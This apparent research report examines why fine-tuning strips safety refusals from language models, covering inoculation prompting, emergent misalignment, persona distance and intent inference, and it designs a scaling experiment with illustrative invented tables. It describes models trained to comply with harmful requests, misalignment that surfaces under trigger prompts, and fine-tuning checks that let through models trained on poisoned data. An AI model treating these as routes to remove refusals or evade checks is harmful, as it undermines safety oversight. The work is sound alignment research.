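The legitimate requests resemble inoculation prompting. This technique adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When tested without the sentence, GPT-4.1 showed far less misalignment than after ordinary training on the same answers.

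This result rules out the simplest version of intent inference. An instruction to be evil is about as clear a sign of harmful purpose as a dataset could contain, yet it made the model safer by default. In a more careful version, the model infers that the fine-tuner wants evil answers only when the instruction is present. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction accounts for the malice in the data, so the model doesn't have to become malicious in general to fit it.

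They also offer a simpler mechanism that doesn't require the model to infer a purpose. The instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to change. A training step pushes up the score of a next token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. If a prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.60, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.40.

Several results support this mechanism. Inoculation works on traits with no moral content, such as answering in Spanish or in capital letters. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that a character called Alice speaks German and another called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model answered in German as Bob too, so the prompt gave protection only when the model had already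 learned to associate Alice with German.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models had more hidden misalignment when they were trained on answers they were less likely to produce themselves. When given its training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

Another experiment used number sequences written by a model that had been told to love owls. After training on these numbers, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal about 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A prompt about hating owls prevented this increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. A model that was good at inferring the purpose of its training data would be unlikely to attribute an owl lover's numbers to hatred of owls, so the word "owl" seems to matter more here than the meaning of the prompt.

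Lower surprise doesn't reduce everything the model learns, though. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models kept writing insecure code when the instruction was absent. Models trained on the legitimate requests did so about as often as models trained without them. The prompts did block the broad misalignment. Wording also matters. Telling the model that its code often has subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

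In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the inoculation prompts often failed to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment from the original models, so the training answers might have stayed surprising to the models despite the prompt. But counting sampled answers can miss large changes in probability. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would produce almost no bad answers, yet it would halve the distance in log probability that training has to cover. The paper also cites evidence from Wichers and colleagues that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly inoculate against it better. Measuring each model's loss on the training answers, with and without the prompt, would show how much less surprising the prompt makes them.

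This evidence concerns broad misalignment and other unwanted traits, so it may not apply to refusals. On StrongREJECT, inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than models that had ordinary training on the same code, although the difference was not significant. Intent inference also doesn't easily explain why benign fine-tuning removes refusals. Nothing in 100 ordinary instructions suggests that their author wants help with crimes, yet fine-tuning on such data removed most refusals in Guo and colleagues' Llama model. The absence of refusals in a dataset like this is weak evidence that its author dislikes them, because ordinary instructions rarely give a model anything to refuse.

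### Distance from the default persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, explain why some lessons stay tied to their training prompt without referring to purpose. They propose that one default persona influences a model's behavior in every context, while each prompt adds a local persona of its own. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared part, so the lesson spreads. Training under a distant prompt changes mainly the local part. They measure how narrowly a lesson spreads as

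Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under a prompt that called it a helpful assistant. It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a difference (Δ) of 16.6 points.

They trained 120 models, using two original models, four behaviors and 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Greater distance correlated with narrower learning, at an average of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the distance directly by training a model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they later trained that model to cheat on coding tasks, the cheating spread to other prompts, and Δ fell from 18.5 points to −0.1.

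This could explain inoculation, because an instruction to be evil probably moves a model far from its default state and keeps the misbehavior there. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found matching evidence in Qwen2.5 models. The inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Other prompts tended to bring back more of the misbehavior when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at 7 billion parameters and 0.77 at 14 billion. Similarity in the prompts' wording predicted this less well (0.67 and 0.51).

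It is less certain that the legitimate requests work in the same way, because they appear in the user's message and Zhao and colleagues varied only system prompts. Their two models also come from different families, so comparing them doesn't show whether size has an effect. If larger models distinguish more sharply between contexts, prompts would confine bad lessons better in larger models even if no model inferred anything about its trainer.

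In one of their smaller experiments, fine-tuning raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B accepted harmful requests from 0% to 100%, but instructing the model to refuse them lowered the rate to 26.2%. The model could evidently still refuse. This fits a change in its default behavior, which the intent-inference and default-persona explanations would both predict.

### Measuring the framing gap

Training models on identical answers, with and without a legitimate reason in the prompts, can distinguish intent inference from the other explanations. If larger models are better at inferring what the fine-tuner wants, the difference in damage should grow with model size. No study found for this report measures that difference directly across sizes. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closest. It applied a form of inoculation between pretraining and post-training to three Nemotron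 3 models. The method was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters but worked at 120 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment outside the training tasks, but not notably within them. The researchers tuned their settings only on the 120-billion-parameter model, and they concluded that size was not the main factor.

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-4.1-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Inoculation worked in both, and misalignment without it was lower than in GPT-4.1. This pattern illustrates a problem with comparing the raw gap across model sizes. Suppose ordinary training makes 5% of a small model's answers misaligned and 40% of a large one's, and giving a legitimate reason reduces both to zero. The gap is 5 points in the small model and 40 in the large one, even though the reason removed all the misalignment in both. Whenever framing works completely,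 the gap equals the misalignment from ordinary training, so it can't help explain why that misalignment varies with size.

To compare model sizes at an equal loss of safety behavior, researchers could take several sizes from one model family and train each on compliant answers to harmful requests until it refuses half as often as it did before. They would train a second copy of each model on the same answers for the same number of steps, but with prompts that give a legitimate reason for the request, such as testing a filter for dangerous text. They would then test every copy on new harmful requests that give no reason.

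A third copy would control for surprise. Its prompts would ask for the same answers but give a hostile reason, such as wanting to hurt someone. The original models would often refuse such prompts, so the researchers would need to select examples whose answers are equally likely under both reasons. They should also check that both kinds of prompt are equally far from the model's default state. The invented numbers below show the share of refusals each copy loses.

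| Explanation | Small model: legitimate reason | Small model: hostile reason | Large model: legitimate reason | Large model: hostile reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent inference | 40% | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Less surprise | 35% | 35% | 20% | 20% |

The legitimate reason protects the large model more in both rows. If larger models follow prompts more closely, any prompt that asks for the answers will make those answers less surprising to a larger model, and the framing gap will grow even if the model infers nothing about purpose. The hostile reason distinguishes the two explanations, because it will protect as well as the legitimate one only if surprise is all that matters.

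The persona explanation would also predict the first row, because an assistant that helps a self-declared attacker is a worse character than one that helps to test a filter. To separate this explanation from intent inference, researchers would still need to put notes about the author outside the dialogue. They should also repeat the test requests with wording that resembles the training prompts. Otherwise, a large model that has tied its misbehavior to a cue, as GPT-4.1 did, would look like one that had inferred an innocent purpose.

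## Combining the tests in one experiment

All four explanations predict that larger models lose their refusals after fewer harmful examples, so measuring that trend again cannot distinguish between them. Researchers could distinguish between them by fine-tuning the same set of models on several datasets, some harmful and some harmless, and comparing how the effect of model size differs between datasets.

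### Why the harmful trend alone cannot decide

An invented example shows the problem. Take the log-odds that a model gives an unsafe answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that it complies divided by the chance that it refuses. Suppose they start at −m and rise by g with each harmful training example:

log-odds after n examples = −m + g × n

The model is equally likely to comply or refuse after m/g examples. A small model with m = 4 and g = 0.1 reaches this point after 40 examples. A large model needs only 20 if either g doubles to 0.2 or m halves to 2. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in each case.

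| Harmful examples | Small model | Large model, g doubled | Large model, m halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 73.1% |

A study that tests the models only after 20 examples gets the same result in both cases. Testing at several points during fine-tuning would show whether m or g had changed, but not why. A larger model could have a higher g because it learns everything faster, separates characters more sharply or infers purposes better. A stronger pull from pretraining could change either number.

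*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to examples in a prompt, adding the evidence from the examples to a starting belief. Its formula predicted how readily Llama-3.1-8B would take on personas such as a psychopath, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. Each further example added less evidence than the one before, but this doesn't help separate m from g. If evidence grew with the square root of n, the small model would need 1,600 examples, and the large one would need 400 whether g doubled or m halved.

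In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) estimated the starting point and the speed separately. Post-training had made harmful behavior less likely at the start in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model picked it up from examples in a prompt as readily as before. They also trained toy models with up to 114 million parameters on artificial data, and found that fine-tuning shifted the starting point more slowly in the larger ones. If chat models behave similarly, the same safety training would leave a larger model with a smaller m. Because these experiments put the examples in the prompt, they offer a way to analyze fine-tuning curves but don't predict their shape.

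### Four lessons for every model

Researchers would make four copies of each model and teach each copy one lesson:

- Harmful answers: the model learns to comply with harmful requests.
- New habit: the model learns something harmless that neither it nor its base version does, such as ending every answer with a remark about the weather.
- Old habit: the model relearns something harmless that its base version often did, that post-training removed, and that has nothing to do with character. Writing in plain paragraphs instead of bulleted lists might qualify.
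- Framed answers: the model learns the same harmful answers, but the prompts give a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as testing a filter.

They would then count how many examples each copy needs before it shows the behavior half the time on new prompts. For framed answers, the new prompts are harmful requests with no reason attached. Suppose the small model needs 40 examples for every lesson. These invented numbers show how many the large model would need under each explanation.

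| Explanation | Harmful answers | New habit | Old habit | Framed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pretraining prior | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Persona | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Intent inference | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The persona explanation also predicts that traits nobody trained, such as cruelty and deceit, will rise together during the harmful lesson, and rise more in the large model than in the small one.

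The table shows a weakness in the simpler test that Bowen and colleagues proposed, which compares one harmful lesson with one benign lesson. If the benign lesson is a switch from bulleted lists to paragraphs, sample efficiency and the pretraining prior both predict that the large model will learn it faster, so this comparison can't tell the two explanations apart. The test also needs a benign lesson that teaches a habit the models did not learn in pretraining.

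### Predictions that need extra assumptions

The least certain entry is the 20 for framed answers in the persona row. It assumes that the legitimate reason does not change the model's character. But a decent assistant might help to test a filter, so the persona explanation could equally predict 80.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how hard it is to separate framing from character. Nadaf calculated the first training step for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, and on the same code requested for teaching. The step on plain insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. In other runs, blocking a few internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The effect of framing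 could well pass through the same directions. Notes about the author placed outside the dialogue are probably a better test than blocking those directions while training on framed answers, because in Nadaf's runs blocking them also stopped the model from learning the trained behavior.

The 80 in the intent-inference row is based on the assumption that the reason has no effect on what the small model learns, and that the large model learns to comply only when someone gives such a reason. Researchers would also need to include the version with a hostile reason, to control for surprise.

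For the pretraining prior, the figure of 40 examples under "new habit" holds only if pretraining neither helps nor hinders a new behavior. If it hinders, as Ji and colleagues' idea of resistance suggests, the large model would need more than 40. The figure of 20 for the old habit holds only if base models of every size showed that habit about equally often.

The sample-efficiency row is based on the assumption that size helps equally with every lesson. Canale's results cast doubt on that, so researchers should use several new habits and several old ones.

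### Running the experiment

The models should come from one family, with the same pretraining data and post-training at every size. Before fine-tuning, researchers should measure each model's log-odds of refusing, which gives m. They could then adjust the amount of safety training until every size starts from about the same m. They should also keep the unadjusted models for comparison. If the size trend appears in the unadjusted models and disappears in the adjusted ones, the larger models were losing refusals faster because they started with a smaller m.

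The choice of filler matters. Bowen and colleagues mixed their harmful answers into passages from books, which the model had to continue. Base models continue text, so this filler also trains the model to behave more like a base model. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fine-tuned only on book passages, although those checks were inconsistent and approved some versions trained on poisoned data. Ordinary chat answers would be a safer filler, and a control copy trained on the filler alone would measure the filler's own effect.

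Researchers should tune the learning rate for each model size on a lesson that is not part of the experiment. They should not match the models on how fast they learn the four lessons, because that speed is what the experiment measures. They should, however, match the copies when comparing traits that the lessons did not train. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as training loss falls, so researchers should compare these traits at the point where each copy complies half of the time. With framed answers, they should also record how quickly each model learns to comply when the reason is present. If a large model learns slowly even when the reason is present, it has not inferred anything about when to comply.

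Counting sampled answers can fail when misbehavior is rare. In Nadaf's experiment, models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the code requested for teaching did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the usual order. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a finer measure:

margin = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

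The two answers to each question have the same length, and the model only has to assign them probabilities. But the margin can reflect differences that don't affect the model's behavior, so researchers should report both measures.

The analysis would fit one line per lesson:

log₂ E = a + b × log₁₀ N

E is the number of examples needed and N is the number of parameters. If a tenfold increase in size halves the number of examples, b is −1, and if it makes no difference, b is 0. The explanations predict different gaps between the lessons' slopes (their values of b), which statisticians call an interaction between size and lesson. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) similarly tracked how performance gaps between kinds of test text changed with model size, using 255 models.

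Before training anything, researchers should register the lessons, the models, the predicted slopes and the smallest difference that counts. Bowen and colleagues' difficulties with Gemma 2, an exception they had not predicted, show why. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, avoids some of this trouble by choosing four of its eight models with a rule fixed in advance. The other four extend the range of sizes in the Qwen and Gemma families. The benchmark leaves out mixtures of experts because LoRA changes them differently, and it would be sensible to leave them out here too.

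### Which open models would do?

No open model family seems to meet every condition. The closest is the set that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) released with *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from base models in the DataDecide collection and gave every model the same post-training, including safety data. For their main data mixture, they used three separate pretraining runs at each of three sizes (150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters) and post-trained each resulting base model four times, which makes 36 models.

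The repeated pretraining runs are valuable because chance differences between runs affect safety. Across 150 one-billion-parameter models, Chang and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around refusals, succeeded. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the random order of the post-training examples for 19%. Among models with the same data mixture, the pretraining run therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variance. With only one model per size, researchers could easily mistake a chance difference between runs for an effect of size. The two seeds in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* can't rule out this mistake, because they repeat only the fine-tuning. However, these percentages have wide margins of error, and resistance to jailbreaks may vary differently from resistance to fine-tuning.

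The drawback is that the largest of these models has only one billion parameters and may be unable to infer much about anyone's purpose. It is also less than seven times the size of the smallest, and DataDecide trains its smaller models on less text.

OLMo 2, from the research institute Ai2, covers a much wider range. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints for the base model and each stage of post-training at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. But training differed between sizes. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on up to 5 trillion, and the largest model received a later version of the post-training recipe. Researchers could remove the post-training difference by post-training all the base models in the same way, but they would still have only one base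 model per size, with no repeat training runs. Ai2's newer OLMo 3 series has only two sizes, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another fully open release, has only two final models.

Several other families are well controlled but stop at pretraining, so researchers would have to add the safety training themselves:

- Pythia models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. There are ten runs at each of five sizes, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), but the largest of these sizes is 410 million parameters.
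- The models in Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues' *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) range from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on eight public datasets.
- Delphi reaches 25 billion parameters with one training recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs, with three seeds at each of the second- and third-largest computing budgets and a single run at the largest.

Delphi looks the most promising of these, but its models were trained on different amounts of text. The largest trained on 600 billion tokens, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model described in Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* trained on only 7 billion. According to the same model card, runs with smaller computing budgets score near chance on standard benchmarks. Such models might not produce answers that are actually harmful, even after they stopped refusing.

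The best available plan is probably to combine two model families, using Chang and colleagues' models to measure how much the results vary between pretraining runs and the OLMo 2 base models to test larger sizes. Chang and colleagues based their post-training on the recipe for the smallest OLMo 2 model, so researchers could apply the same post-training to the whole OLMo 2 family. The models from Minder and colleagues differ in data as well as size, but they could be used to check the lessons, since they include versions of one model with and without a well-behaved character from pretraining. If both versions took equally long to learn the harmful lesson, that lesson would be a poor test of the persona explanation.

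### How many models?

Bowen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many models the experiment would need. Suppose the true harmful slope is as large as the one they measured on Harmful QA, the true slope for a new habit is zero, and both estimates are as uncertain as theirs was, with independent errors. An experiment with 24 models would then have about a 60% chance of finding a significant difference between the slopes. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 38 models. If sample efficiency explained half of the trend, the difference would be half as large, and reaching 80% would take about 150 models.

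Models from a single family should vary less. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size halves the number of examples needed to produce harmful answers but doesn't change the number needed to teach the new habit. Suppose also that the number needed for each lesson typically varies between pretraining runs by a factor of about 1.3, which is a guess, for reasons specific to that lesson. Comparing two sizes would then take about six pretraining runs at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the slopes, or more than 20 if that difference were half as large.

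On the same assumptions, Chang and colleagues' three sizes with three runs each would give only about a one-in-three chance. Adding the four OLMo 2 models would raise it to about two in three, if size has the same effect in both families. Repeating the fine-tuning would help a little by averaging out some noise, but it cannot replace more pretraining runs. A first experiment of this kind could therefore detect a large difference between lessons but would probably miss a small one.

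### Reading mixed results

The real result is unlikely to match any single row of the prediction table, because several explanations can be true together. If they affect m and g separately, their effects multiply. For example, halving m and doubling g in a large model would reduce the number of examples needed from 40 to 2/0.2 = 10, which is two halvings. Counting in halvings therefore lets researchers add the contributions.

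Suppose the large model needs 10 examples for harmful answers, 28 for the new habit, 20 for the old habit and 14 for framed answers. Those are 2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 halvings. The result for the new habit suggests that sample efficiency contributes 0.5. The result for the old habit is 0.5 higher, which suggests that the pretraining prior contributes another 0.5. That leaves 1 for personas and intent inference together. In the prediction table, framing turns intent inference's contribution from one halving into one doubling, a change of 2. Here framing changed the result by 0.5, a quarter as much, so intent inference contributes about 0.25 and personas contribute the remaining 0.75.

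The persona share is whatever remains after the subtractions, so it includes any other cause the lessons fail to measure, and each subtraction adds noise. Researchers should trust this estimate only if untrained traits also shifted more in the larger models. If framing changes the model's character, the split between personas and intent inference means little, and it would be more honest to report their sum.

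There may also be no harmful trend to explain, as could happen in a family like Gemma 2. The other lessons would still be informative. If larger models learned new habits faster but did not lose their refusals any sooner, faster learning alone would not be enough to make a model vulnerable.

### What would refute each explanation

In an experiment this small, a statistically insignificant difference does not refute an explanation. Refuting it requires a margin of error narrow enough to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

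With that caveat, the sample-efficiency explanation is wrong if larger models need as many examples as smaller ones to learn a range of new habits but far fewer to learn to give harmful answers. If larger models learn new habits somewhat faster, but their advantage is clearly smaller than it is for harmful answers, sample efficiency can explain only part of the effect.

The pretraining prior explanation becomes less plausible if larger models relearn old habits no faster than they learn new ones, relative to small models. Its defenders could reply that post-training had suppressed the old habits less firmly than it suppressed compliance, so researchers should measure the starting log-odds for every lesson.

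The results would count against the persona explanation if larger models' speed advantage were no greater for harmful answers than for old habits, and if cruelty and deceit also rose no more in larger models than in smaller ones when all the models complied equally often. The models could still have switched to a character who is harmful in no other way, but such a character would be hard to distinguish from a learned behavior.

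The intent-inference explanation is wrong if a legitimate reason protects large models no better than small ones, even though the large models recognize the reason as legitimate. Researchers can check whether they recognize it by asking them before training. Without that check, the same result could mean that the models missed the cue, which is a serious possibility at one billion parameters.

The experiment would refute all four explanations if larger models learned faster than smaller ones only on harmful answers, with no shift in other traits and no extra protection from framing. The cause would then probably lie in the refusals themselves, and the uniform wording that Huang and colleagues studied would be worth examining.
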